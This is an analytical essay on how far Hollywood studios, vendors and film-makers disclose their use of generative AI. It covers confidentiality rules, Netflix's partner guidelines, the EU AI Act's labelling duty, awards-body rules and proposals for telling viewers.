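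These rules also leave artists with little proof. Subtitlers must return or destroy all their working materials at the end of a job. Netflix's *Introduction, Overview, Approach*, a set of security rules, requires productions to permanently delete data they no longer need and to watermark the material they hand over to identify the recipient. There are good reasons for this, since a stolen episode could spread online within hours. But an artist who wanted to tell a journalist about the smoke might have no file left to show, and if they leaked a watermarked one, it could be traced to them.

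NBCUniversal's policy *Social Media* (2023) forbids people working on its productions to share behind-the-scenes material. It still lets them report to the authorities, discuss unlawful acts at work, and talk about pay, hours and conditions as federal labour law allows. A staff illustrator could probably tell colleagues that AI had cut her hours, but not show them the costume it designed. The labour law doesn't protect independent contractors, and many effects artists work outside the United States.

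### AI companies and their clients

New York magazine's 2025 feature on hidden AI use included an adviser to studios whose work was mostly covered by NDAs. In the same feature, Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, declined to name films that had used the company's models.

The adviser's NDAs are weak evidence that studios are hiding AI in particular, because consultants on budgets or marketing sign NDAs too. Valenzuela's refusal is stronger evidence, because naming a hit film could win an AI company customers. Runway had already publicized its partnership with Lionsgate, so it talks about clients when they agree, and its other clients most likely had not agreed. But a supplier whose tools had made only a few storyboards for famous films could give the same answer and let people assume the tools had been used for more.

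AI companies can make claims about the whole industry instead of naming clients. In Tech Brew's *A ‘clean’ video generator could help Hollywood dodge legal risks* (2025), Naeem Talukdar, the chief executive of Moonvalley, said that nearly every studio was using AI for early previsualization. This is plausible, but he sells AI to studios, and he named none that a reporter could ask to confirm it. He also predicted that by the end of 2025 cinemas might show a big-budget film made in significant part with generative AI, and that viewers might not notice, which makes the prediction hard to disprove.

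### What Netflix's partners have to report

Netflix has published the most detailed rules on what partners must tell a studio about AI. TheWrap's *Netflix Sets Guidelines for Generative AI Use in Content Production* covered them when they appeared in August 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted the same wording on his blog that November (Willison, 2025).

Under Netflix's guidance, production companies and vendors must tell their Netflix contact about any intended use of generative AI. According to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, telling the contact may be enough if the use meets five conditions. The output must not copy protected work. The tool must not store production material or learn from it. Partners should use a secure business version of the tool where possible. The generated material must be temporary. The use must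 not replace performances or union work without consent.

| What a partner wants to do | What Netflix requires |
|---|---|
| Make mood boards, reference images or temporary mock-ups | Notice in advance, if the use meets the other conditions |
| Put generated material in the finished programme | Written approval |
| Generate a main character or a setting central to the story | Written approval |
| Make a digital replica of a performer | Written approval and the performer's documented consent |
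| Put an unreleased script, footage or cast details into an AI tool | Explicit approval |
| Train a model on another artist's work | Written approval and legal clearance |

Cineuropa's *Netflix unveils guidelines for the use of generative AI in content production* lists the uses in the first row. They are mostly pre-production work.

Netflix's rules for finished footage are slightly inconsistent. In one passage Netflix says that such footage "will" need written approval, and in another that a use that fails any of the five conditions "may" need it. Marketing Mind reported that even a background item might need review if it contributes to the story. Because the rules are unclear, it would be safer for a vendor to ask before adding even an effect like smoke.

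The rule against putting unreleased material into AI tools protects secrets, but it also gives some artists another reason to hide their use of AI, because an artist who uploads a frame to a public image generator without permission breaks the confidentiality rules as well as the AI rules. If partners use only tools that store nothing, the AI company may know that a studio is a customer but have no record of which shots its model made.

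Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator, says in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review* that Netflix's guidance works only if partners comply. Netflix can't easily tell AI-generated smoke from simulated smoke by eye, so it relies on vendors to be honest, and vendors rely on their freelancers to be honest with them.

Netflix told investors that most of the AI work on about 300 of its titles took place in post-production. Much of that work was presumably meant for the finished programmes and so needed written approval. If its partners complied with that requirement, Netflix probably has records that would let it name many of these titles.

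Netflix has not published a list of the titles that used AI. In October 2026 Sung Q Lee, who oversees Netflix's Asia-Pacific productions, told an audience at the Busan film festival that "about 300" titles had used AI but did not name them, according to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec*.

In the guidance's section on viewers, Netflix warns partners against fabricated footage that people could mistake for real events, because it wants viewers to be able to trust what they see. But partners can follow that rule by leaving out such footage, without telling viewers which of the remaining footage AI made.

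### Rules at other studios

NBCUniversal's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), a one-page document for crews on its Canadian productions, is stricter. Crew members need written approval from the studio before using any generative AI tool. If they plan to use one or have already used one, they must immediately tell the line producer or a studio lawyer. The studio can refuse for any reason, including the risk that AI would weaken its copyright in the production. Anyone who breaks the rules may have to leave the production.

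A stricter rule may not give the studio better information. At NBCUniversal, a designer who wants ten costume ideas by the next morning would have to wait for written approval, and might generate them at home without asking. At Netflix, the designer could just send a message. Netflix may therefore hear about more minor uses, although NBCUniversal has more control over the uses it hears about.

Disney, Amazon, Sony, Paramount and Warner Bros. do not appear to have published comparable rules. Amazon has described its approach only in general terms. In Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), Albert Cheng, head of AI Studios at Amazon MGM, spoke of strict guardrails on AI and people making the decisions. A vendor couldn't tell from this whether it needs permission to generate a smoke effect with AI. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Use AI to Speed Up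 TV, Film Production* (2026), Amazon planned to invite some partners to test its tools in a closed trial in March, so it may have given them more detail in private.

These studios may have AI rules they haven't published, because companies often keep such documents internal. Moonbug, which makes the children's series *Cocomelon*, has an AI policy and a "Studio AI Bible" for its artists on how to use the technology. The public learned about both documents from *Cocomelon's Studio Tells Its Artists to Start Experimenting With AI*, by 404 Media reporters who had seen them.

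Rules like these can move a use of AI from the first level of disclosure, where the studio doesn't know about it, to the second, where partners know in confidence. The studio might then tell its insurer or a guild at a confidential briefing, but neither Netflix nor NBCUniversal promises in these rules to tell viewers.

### The jets in *Top Gun: Maverick*

Studios were hiding computer work from viewers well before they had generative AI. Paramount's *Top Gun: Maverick* (2022), in which Tom Cruise plays a navy pilot, is a well-documented case. CinemaBlend's *Epic Top Gun* reported that Skydance, one of the production companies, released a video that presented the flying as real and mocked computer-generated imagery (CGI). Cruise insisted there was no CGI on the planes, according to RedShark News' *Why do some movies still insist there is no CGI*.

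There was some truth in this, because the actors did fly in fighter jets, sitting behind the pilots. But the film also has 2,400 visual effects shots, and *Top Gun* (Hogg, 2023) describes how they were made. When a scene needed four jets, the crew typically filmed one or two and artists added the others. Artists also gave real jets new digital surfaces to make them look like different aircraft. A small jet called the L-39 stood in for the enemy's much more capable Su-57, and animators created manoeuvres that no aircraft available to the production could perform.

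The effects team did not help to promote the film while it was in cinemas. VFX Voice's *Meet the 2023 VFX Oscar Contenders* reported that the team had been "grounded from promoting the film", but did not specify who had given the order. VFX Voice is the magazine of the Visual Effects Society, which wants more recognition for effects artists. The silence lasted about nine months. The film opened in May 2022, and the effects supervisor, Ryan Tudhope, was explaining the digital jets to befores & afters by February 2023 and to VFX Voice by March, shortly before the Oscars.

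The studio had no obvious legal reason to hide the digital jets. Florian Gellinger, who runs the effects company RISE, suggested a commercial reason in Hogg (2024), *What Do You Mean, No CGI?*. He said studios pay stars partly to market a film and don't want to weaken that marketing by suggesting that a performance was not entirely real. Jonas Ussing, an effects supervisor who makes a video series about supposedly CGI-free films, told Hogg that studios gain enormous publicity from saying how much they did without computers. A studio that sells a film on its star's stunts has the same reason to hide an AI face replacement.

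Viewers of *Top Gun: Maverick* could have learned from the credits that artists had done a lot of digital work, because films like this list hundreds of effects artists. But credits usually name people and companies, not their software, so a viewer can't tell from them whether an effects house's artists simulated the smoke or generated it with AI.

### If nobody objected to AI

*Top Gun: Maverick* suggests that studios would hide some AI even if it were legally safe and the guilds accepted it. However, it can't show what they would do if nobody objected to AI, because many people looked down on CGI. The film critic Peter Howell told Hogg that making films with little or no CGI had become "a status thing".

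Confidentiality terms also cover uncontroversial work. Netflix's subtitlers need permission to list a series on a CV, though hardly anyone avoids a series because a person translated it. Even if AI were as uncontroversial as subtitling, artists would still have to keep quiet about unreleased films, because studios don't want rivals to know their plots, release plans or budgets.

Vendors would also still have a financial reason to hide their use of AI from studios. Suppose a vendor charges $100,000 for a sequence that takes its artists ten weeks, and AI cuts that to four. If the studio finds out, it may ask for a discount. Otherwise, the vendor can keep the saving until competitors start offering lower prices. A vendor that had worked out how to generate steady, film-quality faces with a model would also want to keep the method secret, at least until it could win more work by advertising it.

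If nobody objected, though, studios would have less reason to stay silent after a film came out. Effects companies like to show how they made a difficult shot, and studios often let them after the release. Artists could then name the AI tools they used as casually as they now name Nuke, the compositing software.

Some people who are now silent may also speak when their agreements expire. Under the two-year term that Keywords Studios describes, a subtitler who received a script in March 2026 could discuss it in March 2028. If effects artists have similar terms, those who worked on films in 2025 and 2026 could start talking in 2027 and 2028. But some NDAs last longer, and an artist who still wants work from the same studio may stay quiet even after the agreement ends.

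A survey of effects vendors could show how much of the silence is specific to AI. Vendors would report how often they had asked to publicize their work on released films and how often studios had refused, with separate figures for AI and conventional effects. If studios refused both at similar rates, ordinary trade secrecy would probably explain most of the vendors' silence, but if they refused AI requests far more often, something about AI would have to explain the difference. The survey would need to be anonymous, since the refusals may be confidential too, and it should also cover work that vendors never asked to publicize because they expected studios to refuse.

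## Why do some studios and directors talk openly about AI?

Most of the people and companies that talk openly about AI have something to gain. Netflix, Amazon and the director Jon Erwin have discussed it in public, even though they have the same reasons to keep quiet as the rest of Hollywood.

| Who spoke | What they disclosed | To whom, and when | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | A generated building collapse in *The Eternaut* | Investors, July 2025 | Confidence that AI will cut costs |
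| Netflix | 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment* | Investors, July 2026 | The same, plus support for its purchase of InterPositive |
| Jon Erwin | A river and other surroundings in *Young Washington* | Journalists, summer 2026 | Publicity for the film and for his AI venture |
| Amazon | Three series from a fund for AI-supported productions | The press, May 2026 | New series, and customers for its cloud computing |
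| Lionsgate | A stake in Runway and plans for AI-generated series | The press, June 2026 | A rise in the value of its stake |
| Asteria | Generated crowds, longer shots and clean-up work | A television station, August 2026 | Clients |
| Martin Scorsese | AI storyboards | The public, June 2026 | Success for a company he advises |
| George Lucas | No use of his own, only approval | An interviewer, 2026 | Nothing obvious |

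### What Netflix's savings are measured against

*NFLX (2025 - Q2)*, a summary of Netflix's July 2025 earnings call, reports that AI tools completed the building-collapse effects sequence in *The Eternaut* ten times faster and at a cost that would not have been feasible otherwise. A year later, Ted Sarandos said that the footage in *The American Experiment* took half the time and half the money.

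Netflix did not publish a price or a number of working days for either production. It presumably made each sequence only once and compared the actual cost with an estimate for another method. The Economist describes the alternatives for *The American Experiment* only as "other options", and Netflix refers to "traditional methods" in its July letter.

Whether AI saves money on a historical battle depends heavily on what the producers would have made without it. Suppose the AI version cost $1m and a re-enactment with horses and hundreds of extras would have cost $2m. If the producers would otherwise have paid for the re-enactment, AI halved the cost. But many documentaries just show old paintings while a historian talks, which might cost $100,000. If the producers would have done that instead, AI added $900,000 to their spending and made the programme more exciting.

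Netflix's letter mentions productions that would have had to leave out key shots without generative AI. Using AI to make a shot doesn't save money if the production would otherwise have dropped the shot. Netflix could still be right that AI saves money on other shots.

Netflix's total spending won't show whether AI is saving it money either. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, reported that Netflix could spend up to $20 billion on content this year, compared with $17.1 billion in 2025. Sarandos said the company would probably put its AI savings into more content, so its budget may not shrink.

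Comparisons of speed have a similar problem. Eline van der Velden, who created the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood, showed The Economist how to make a ten-second clip of British police arresting Norwood. The clip took four minutes to generate, and she said that filming it on location would have taken half a day. She also said that a professional clip would need more takes. Generating a hundred takes one after another, at four minutes each, would take nearly seven hours, plus the time needed to review them.

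A fairer test would be for Netflix to get bids for the same sequence from a conventional effects house and an AI company, then publish the final bills, including the cost of rejected attempts and corrections.

### Investors who want good news

Netflix also has an expensive purchase to justify. It paid $587m for InterPositive, which had fewer than 20 employees, according to eNCA. Sarandos told investors in July that it was still "early days" for results from the purchase, so the savings on *The American Experiment* do not show that InterPositive was worth the price.

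The news about AI did not stop Netflix's shares from falling. They dropped by as much as 9% after the July results, Gerut reported, as the company's revenue growth slowed. By 20 October they were down about 25% for the year, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (2026). John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, listed slower growth in profit margins among investors' concerns. Cheaper effects would help margins, which gives Netflix more reason to talk about them.

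But talking about savings from AI may have become more awkward. In October, Netflix announced that it would lay off about 6% of its workforce, nearly 1,000 people, as part of wider "organizational changes". Employees who hear about AI savings in the same month may connect them to the layoffs, whether or not AI was a cause.

Netflix made these disclosures to investors, and few subscribers read shareholder letters, but the company must have known that newspapers would repeat them. Fear of how audiences would react evidently did not stop it from naming a few titles.

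### Jon Erwin's films and his AI business

Few directors have talked about AI as freely as Jon Erwin. In 2025 he used it for a sequence about the origins of the giant Goliath in *House of David*, a biblical series for Amazon's Prime Video. He has said the second season contained more than 350 AI shots.

For *Young Washington*, he used a process that his company developed with Luma, which makes AI video generators. The crew films the actors without a green screen or motion-capture suits, and the software generates the setting around them. eNCA reported that the director can see a version within minutes and shoot another take if something is wrong. With conventional effects, the director might not discover the problem until weeks later, after the actors have left.

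By 22 July *Young Washington* had taken more than $40m, double its production budget. It may not have made a profit by then, because cinemas usually keep about half of ticket sales and the film also had advertising costs. But it sold plenty of tickets even though its director had talked about AI, which is some evidence against the idea that disclosure ruins a film. That evidence is limited because nobody knows how many ticket buyers had heard about the AI.

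Erwin gains more from publicity than most directors would. In April his production company, Wonder Project, and Luma launched a joint venture, Innovative Dreams, so an article about his generated river also advertises the venture. Erwin needs other film-makers to know that his method exists, whereas an effects house with a similar method might keep it secret from competitors.

He may also be used to disapproval. He started out in the 1990s with a $3,000 digital camera, when a 35mm film camera cost $300,000 and established film-makers saw digital technology as a threat to the prestige of their craft. He has a business interest, but he may still be sincere in hoping, as he told The Economist, that AI will change Hollywood's "unsustainable economics", in which high costs push studios towards endless sequels.

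### Companies that sell AI or computing power

Amazon sells computing power as well as films. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), works for many of the big studios, and the AWS executive Samira Panah Bakhtiar calls it the "invisible backbone" of entertainment. Video generators need a great deal of computing, and The Economist suggests that AWS promotes AI in Hollywood partly to earn a return on its huge investment in data centres.

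This helps explain the GenAI Creators' Fund, which AWS runs with Amazon MGM. A series that few people watch could still be useful to Amazon if it persuaded other studios to rent more computers. An ordinary studio would risk the same backlash by announcing the same series, but without that benefit. So it is not very surprising that Amazon continued with AI after it lost *Punky Duck*.

Google is in a similar position, because it sells cloud computing and its Veo video models are popular in Hollywood. In *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn’t on Screen*, Albert Lai (2026), a director at Google Cloud, argued that AI is best used to speed up workflows, not to replace creative vision. He may be right, but his employer would profit from faster workflows.

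Lionsgate, which had worked with the AI company Runway since 2024, took a stake in it in June 2026. *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* (Chitwood, 2026) reported that the two companies would make short AI-generated series based on Lionsgate's existing films and shows. As a part-owner, Lionsgate benefits if other studios come to see Runway's tools as normal.

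The two companies did not reveal which franchises they would use, perhaps for a simple reason such as unfinished negotiations. Naming a franchise would also make people ask whether its stars and writers had agreed, and it would give fans something specific to be angry about.

Lionsgate announced its AI partnership itself but has been less forthcoming about problems. In September 2025 TheWrap reported, citing an unnamed person, that the studio's library had proved too small to train a useful model.

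Runway advertises how hard its work is to spot. In May it said that with a strong enough story, the technology was often "good enough to become invisible", according to eNCA. That would appeal both to film-makers who want viewers to concentrate on the story and to those who would rather not mention AI.

### Famous directors

George Lucas, who created *Star Wars*, has compared opponents of generative AI to people who objected to cars because they were more dangerous than horses. "There's nothing you can do about it," he said. "It's the future." Lucas sold his company to Disney in 2012 for about $4 billion, so he doesn't depend on anyone hiring him. He was giving an opinion about the industry, not disclosing that a particular film used AI.

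Martin Scorsese disclosed using AI, but only for storyboards, which cinema audiences don't see. He has a role at the company that makes the tool and is unlikely to lose work over the disclosure. A junior illustrator who praised the same software might lose work with art directors who hate it.

Fame doesn't protect everyone, though. Jorge Gutiérrez and Natasha Lyonne were well known when they announced their AI projects, and both faced personal attacks. Lucas had no project for people to boycott, whereas Gutiérrez and Lyonne planned to put AI on the screen, and Gutiérrez planned to use it in animation, where many artists fear for their jobs.

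Some powerful people have preferred to discuss AI privately first. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, revealed in August that the producer Kathleen Kennedy, who ran Lucasfilm for more than a decade, had quietly brought together Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley to talk about it. Rushfield took part. The group then published a framework in favour of AI under human control. Publishing principles is a step towards openness, but it doesn't reveal which films used AI.

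Stars' representatives have also become more positive about AI. Alexandra Shannon of the talent agency CAA told The Economist that some of her clients worried in 2023 about protecting their faces and voices, but are now excited about the opportunities as long as they get "consent, controls and compensation". She did not name the clients, and CAA has an interest in their enthusiasm because it negotiates such deals.

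### What the open examples have in common

Nearly all the footage that film-makers have chosen to discuss is spectacular, showing a falling building, battles, huge crowds or a dangerous river. AI does not replace a lead actor in any of these examples. Erwin stresses that actors drive all the performances. Bryn Mooser, a co-founder of Asteria, says in NBC News' *Production studio in Southern California embraces AI* (2026) that his company does not make AI actors.

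These are sensible examples to choose. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 61% of Americans accepted AI visual effects, and generating a river doesn't require an actor's consent. Film-makers can also say that the scene would have been too dangerous or expensive without AI, which implies that nobody lost work on it.

That argument may weaken as AI gets cheaper. Christopher Nolan shot *The Odyssey* across three continents, and Matt Damon, who stars in it, doubts that studios will pay to make films that way for much longer. A studio that generates Greece with AI because it costs less than sending a crew could still call the real location unaffordable, even though it would have paid for the trip a few years earlier.

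The uses known from anonymous testimony, such as office work, small elements of shots and the backgrounds of pictures, are mostly less exciting. They mainly reduce hours of work, often for people who were paid by the hour. A studio would find it hard to get good publicity from needing two illustrators instead of ten.

However, the uses people discuss openly and those they describe anonymously overlap more than the descriptions suggest. Mooser listed filling out crowds, extending shots, removing unwanted things and "in-betweening". Crowds used to require extras or effects artists. In-betweening, which means drawing the frames between an animator's main poses, was traditionally a job for junior artists. Mooser discussed these tasks openly, but a junior animator might describe the same software as their replacement.

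Some open uses of AI don't fit the pattern, such as Tilly Norwood and Amazon's Turkish melodrama *Castle Walls*. Norwood is famous because she is artificial, so hiding the AI would remove the reason for her fame.

### Is Hollywood becoming more open?

Recent events support eNCA's July story that Hollywood is becoming more open about AI. Netflix named one title in its July 2025 announcement and three in its letter a year later. Lionsgate and A24 announced deals with AI companies in June 2026. But the story includes no count of disclosures, and most of the people quoted in it sell AI tools or use them in their own productions.

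The number of disclosures can also rise while the share of AI-assisted titles that are disclosed falls. Netflix has named three of the 300 or so titles on which it said it used generative AI, or 1%. The number of titles on which it used the technology in 2025 is not public, but if it were 20, for example, and Netflix named only *The Eternaut*, it would have named 5% that year. The number of named titles would then have tripled while the share fell from 5% to 1%.

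More people spoke openly in the autumn. On 29 September, *AI Has Already Impacted How Creatives Are Pitching Films* (Cobb, 2026) reported that Jon Flynn, who runs Fox's FoxNXT division, had said AI was already changing film pitches. His statement matters because pitches are normally private, although he was describing a general trend. In October, Фильм Про reported that producers were talking publicly about savings and that well-known directors were urging colleagues not to ignore the tools. Steven Soderbergh discussed a specific film, his John Lennon documentary, and Amazon released *Castle Walls* as an AI production. Netflix, however, still gave its total without listing the titles.

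Lionsgate's short series should provide another test, since the studio will have to name the franchises when it releases the series. It would be even more revealing if a studio disclosed something that didn't benefit it, such as a generated sequence that its artists had to remake by hand.

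## What must viewers and awards bodies be told, and should they be told more?

Studios mostly decide for themselves which uses of AI to disclose, but European law now limits that choice. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they show them a deep fake. Under the Act, a deep fake is AI-generated or AI-altered sound, pictures or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Depending on how regulators interpret it, this definition could cover a good deal of film-making.

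### The European rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act. It came into force on 27 July, just before Article 50 took effect, and left the article's start date unchanged. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it delayed only one part of Article 50. Companies whose AI generators were already on the market got until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks, which viewers can't see, to the output.

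The European Commission (2026) explained in guidelines from 20 July that the labelling duty still applies to evidently artistic or fictional films, but that their makers can disclose a deep fake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission did not prescribe the notice's wording or place, but it expects viewers to be told by the time they first see the deep fake, in a notice they won't easily overlook. A line deep in the closing credits would therefore be risky, and a sentence at the start of the film would be safer.

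Labels may be rare in cinemas for a while, because companies don't have to label deep fakes they made before 2 August. If a vendor made an actor's face younger in May 2026, the film doesn't need a notice about it, even if the film opens in May 2027.

The duty falls on the "deployer", the company that decides to use an AI system and how. American companies are covered if they expect people in the EU to see the result, as most Hollywood studios do. In a long chain of contractors, though, it may be hard to tell which company is the deployer. The Commission says, for example, that a business is not a deployer if it orders an advert from an agency without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI. A studio that never asks its vendors about AI could argue that it is in the same position, and that the vendor should have arranged the label.

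Netflix would find that argument harder to make, because its partners need written approval to put generated material in a finished programme. The European rule may therefore give studios another reason for "don't ask, don't tell". That would leave the duty with companies that have little power to carry it out, since an effects house can't add a notice to the start of another company's film. The Commission suggests that deployers put labelling conditions in their contracts with distributors, but a small vendor would struggle to insist on them.

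National authorities enforce the rule and can fine a large company up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can't recognise a good face replacement by watching the film, so they will probably depend on complaints, which anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can file. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

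### A generated crowd and a younger star

Suppose a studio makes a thriller in 2027 and shows it in France. The studio uses AI to generate the crowd in a football stadium and to make the star look 30 years younger.

The generated crowd probably needs no notice. The Commission thinks AI-generated backgrounds and special effects in ordinary film production are unlikely to mislead audiences, and it says real actors in front of a generated historical city are not a deep fake. It treats fully AI-generated actors as likely deep fakes, though, and a crowd is a background made of people. A stadium crowd seen from far away is scenery, but a generated woman who turns to the hero and screams is closer to an actor, and the Commission did not say how close the camera has to get before the disclosure duty applies.

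The same crowd in a documentary might well need an ordinary label. The Commission lists inauthentic people, places and events in documentaries among the things likely to deceive, and it applies the stricter rules when a work is both creative and informative. Film-makers could reply that viewers know no camera recorded a battle fought before cameras existed. *The American Experiment* won't test that argument, because Netflix was already describing its AI-enhanced battles in July.

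The de-aged star does need a notice, though the lighter duty applies. The Commission lists de-ageing as a likely deep fake, along with digital replicas and performances simulated in whole or in part. Minor cosmetic adjustments are generally exempt, so a studio can probably soften a few laugh lines without a notice, but it would need one to remove 30 years. It is unclear whether taking ten years off an actress requires a notice.

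It is also unclear which AI changes to a voice count as deep fakes. Reducing the noise in a recording does not create one if it doesn't change the words or the way of speaking. Today, a film that used AI to correct its actors' pronunciation, as *The Brutalist* did, might have to disclose it.

Article 50 also covers only AI. If *Here* were made now, it would need a notice for the young Tom Hanks, whose face was created with AI, but *Gemini Man* probably would not need one for its digitally modelled young Will Smith, whose face is at least as artificial. That is an odd distinction for viewers who want to know whether a face is real.

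### New York and California

New York's law on synthetic performers, in effect since June 2026, applies to advertising. People who produce an advert must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains, or pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts an advert for a film or series if the synthetic performer appears in the advert as it does in the work. A trailer that showed the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood as she appears in the film would therefore need no notice, but a trailer in which a generated woman recommended a film she wasn't in would need one.

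California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires makers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in generated pictures, video and sound, and to offer a free tool that detects them. The law exempts services that provide only films, television and similar entertainment that users did not make. So neither state's law requires a studio to tell viewers about the use of AI in a feature film.

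The hidden marks that California and the EU require could still be useful inside the industry. A studio that suspects a vendor of generating smoke with AI could run the delivered file through a detection tool. The tool would detect a mark only if the vendor used a popular generator and the mark survived compositing.

### What the awards bodies ask

In 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, stated that generative AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. *Hollywood Needs AI*, a guest column in TheWrap, treated this as a welcome for the technology. The Academy has since become stricter. Hannan reported in May 2026 that an acting performance is now eligible only if a human demonstrably gave it, and that the Academy can ask about a film's use of AI and the extent of its human authorship.

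The acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, but Hannan pointed out that it leaves studios free to use AI for extras and minor roles. A generated stadium crowd would not affect the star's eligibility. Eligibility is harder to judge when AI alters the star's own performance. Adrien Brody would probably still qualify for *The Brutalist*, since he spoke the lines himself, but it is less clear how voters should treat a performance in which a model put the star's face on somebody else's body for 20 minutes.

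The Academy relies on film-makers to tell it how they used AI, but they may not know what their vendors and freelancers did. A rival, a guild member or a journalist is more likely than the Academy to discover a mistake in their answers. The Academy can then act, and it has withdrawn nominations for other breaches, including one in 2014 after a songwriter emailed voters about his song. But its right to ask questions doesn't oblige it to publish the answers, so viewers may learn nothing from the process.

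The Television Academy, which runs the Primetime Emmys, also reserves the right to ask how an entry used AI. Hannan wants the Television Academy, the Golden Globes and the British film academy BAFTA to require demonstrable human authorship and to specify which uses of AI they allow.

Two big American festivals have accepted films made with generative AI. Sundance premiered Connie He's animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* in January 2026, according to Magpie, and Hannan mentioned an entirely AI-generated film due to open at Tribeca. People knew about the AI in both films, so the selections don't show how a festival would treat a film-maker who hid it.

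### The case for telling viewers

People who object to AI in films can't avoid it if they don't know which films use it. In a British YouGov poll that Hannan cites, 39% of people did not consider it acceptable for film-makers to use AI, while 48% did. More people also supported than opposed making films that use AI ineligible for major awards. That rule would have made *The Brutalist* ineligible for the three Oscars it won.

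A studio could answer that people with strong preferences usually look for products that meet them. Kosher food carries a certificate, and nobody expects a label on everything else. Viewers who want films without AI could likewise look for ones that promise it. This answer has some merit, but a kosher certificate is useful only because an inspector has visited the factory, and nobody inspects films for AI.

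A second reason for disclosure is to give honest credit, which people in Hollywood argued about long before AI. After Natalie Portman won an Oscar for playing a ballerina in *Black Swan* (2010), her dance double, Sarah Lane, said she had done nearly all the full-body dancing herself. The director, Darren Aronofsky, replied that 111 of the film's 139 dance shots were of Portman. Viewers couldn't judge for themselves because the production had put Portman's face on Lane's body in some shots, but a published list of those shots would have helped.

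However, film credits have never recorded exactly who did what. Some screenwriters are paid well to rewrite famous films without credit, and audiences don't seem to feel cheated. But those writers agreed to the arrangement and can ask the WGA to settle a dispute over credit, while a concept artist who lost a job to an image generator didn't agree to that and has no credit to dispute.

That artist may not know why the work disappeared. Production jobs in Los Angeles County fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Hannan. AI can't explain all of that, since the strikes and the end of the streaming boom fell in the same period. At a panel reported in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood’s digital script*, the media scholar Miranda Banks said AI had "crashed into an industry already fractured by the streaming gold rush". If productions disclosed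 which tasks they gave to AI, workers could begin to separate its effect from those other causes. At the same event, the law professor Jack Lerner said the tools workers need include transparency about algorithms and enforceable rules on consent.

Studios could give this information to unions privately, without labeling the film. That would be enough for some workers, and it would probably be more detailed than anything a studio would publish. But it wouldn't help effects artists abroad or non-union freelancers, who may see only what studios disclose publicly.

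AI Magazine (2026) reported that almost two-thirds of film-makers think productions should clearly communicate their AI use to audiences. However, it credited the figure to the International Documentary Association. Documentary makers have more reason than most to care whether viewers trust the footage, so the makers of superhero films might answer differently.

### The case against

The usual objection to labels is that nobody can say how much AI use should require one. A rule that covers every machine-learning tool would put a label on almost every large film. If the rule covered only generative AI, a film would need a label because a designer generated one picture for a meeting, but the film with the digital Will Smith would not.

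Any disclosure threshold will produce some silly results, but some are still workable. Netflix's rules for its partners already distinguish the finished programme from temporary material such as mood boards, and the company could use the same distinction to decide what to tell viewers. It would mostly be publishing information it already collects.

Film-makers can also point out that they have always used tools without announcing them. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used AI to separate its actors from the background, and viewers lost nothing by not knowing. The argument is convincing for that kind of work but less so for a performance, because people admire actors for what they did. Software that alters an actor's Hungarian affects the judgement of viewers who praise it and of Oscar voters. A long habit of silence is also a weak defence. The studio behind *Top Gun: Maverick* left audiences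 with the wrong idea about its jets, and many viewers would presumably have liked to know the truth.

The best argument against labels is that they penalize honest film-makers. Disclosing AI use tends to reduce trust, so a director who voluntarily labels one generated shot may lose viewers to a director who hides fifty. Careful film-makers who ask their vendors about AI use and record the answers are the most likely to suffer.

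This is a serious problem for voluntary labels, but much less so for an enforced rule that applies to everyone. If most big films carried the same notice, viewers who avoided them all would have little left to watch, and the notice would lose its stigma. It might also become useless if people stopped noticing it. California requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer, and businesses post so many that people walk past without reading them. To avoid this, a film label would have to be narrow enough that many films didn't need it.

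These arguments support telling viewers about some uses of AI but not others. The case for disclosure is strong for altered or invented performances and for generated events in documentaries, where knowing about the AI would change what people think they have seen. It is weak for background removal. Generated scenery falls in between, because most people accept it but the artists who used to paint it have a claim to an accurate record of how it was made.

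### Four proposals

Hannan ends a series for Duke University by proposing an AI rating for films. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big studios and runs America's age ratings, would put each film in a tier according to how much AI its makers used. Using AI only to automate repetitive tasks would result in a lower rating than using it to generate whole images or sequences.

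An advantage of an AI rating is that viewers already understand ratings. But the parents who rate films for the MPA can see violence and hear swearing, while they often can't tell whether a person or AI made a skyline, so the rating would depend on forms that the studios fill in. The studios also fund the MPA, and could ask it to set the tiers so that most of their films landed in the lowest one. Producers also don't have to submit their films for a rating.

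The framework that Kathleen Kennedy's group published in August 2026 provides a vocabulary for an industry in which people use "AI" to mean everything from noise removal to fake actors. It is not a labelling scheme. Rushfield traced it to a first meeting in November 2023 at the Los Angeles studio of the artist Refik Anadol. Kennedy organised the talks with Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, and 120 people attended the event that produced the document.

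According to Magpie, the framework has three categories. "Utility techniques" solve technical problems, such as removing noise or tracing actors. In "human generative workflows", artists closely direct a generative model, often after training it on their own work, and revise the results in detail. "Machine-generative" material comes purely from prompts and replaces human work. The group hopes these terms will help people negotiate contracts and credits.

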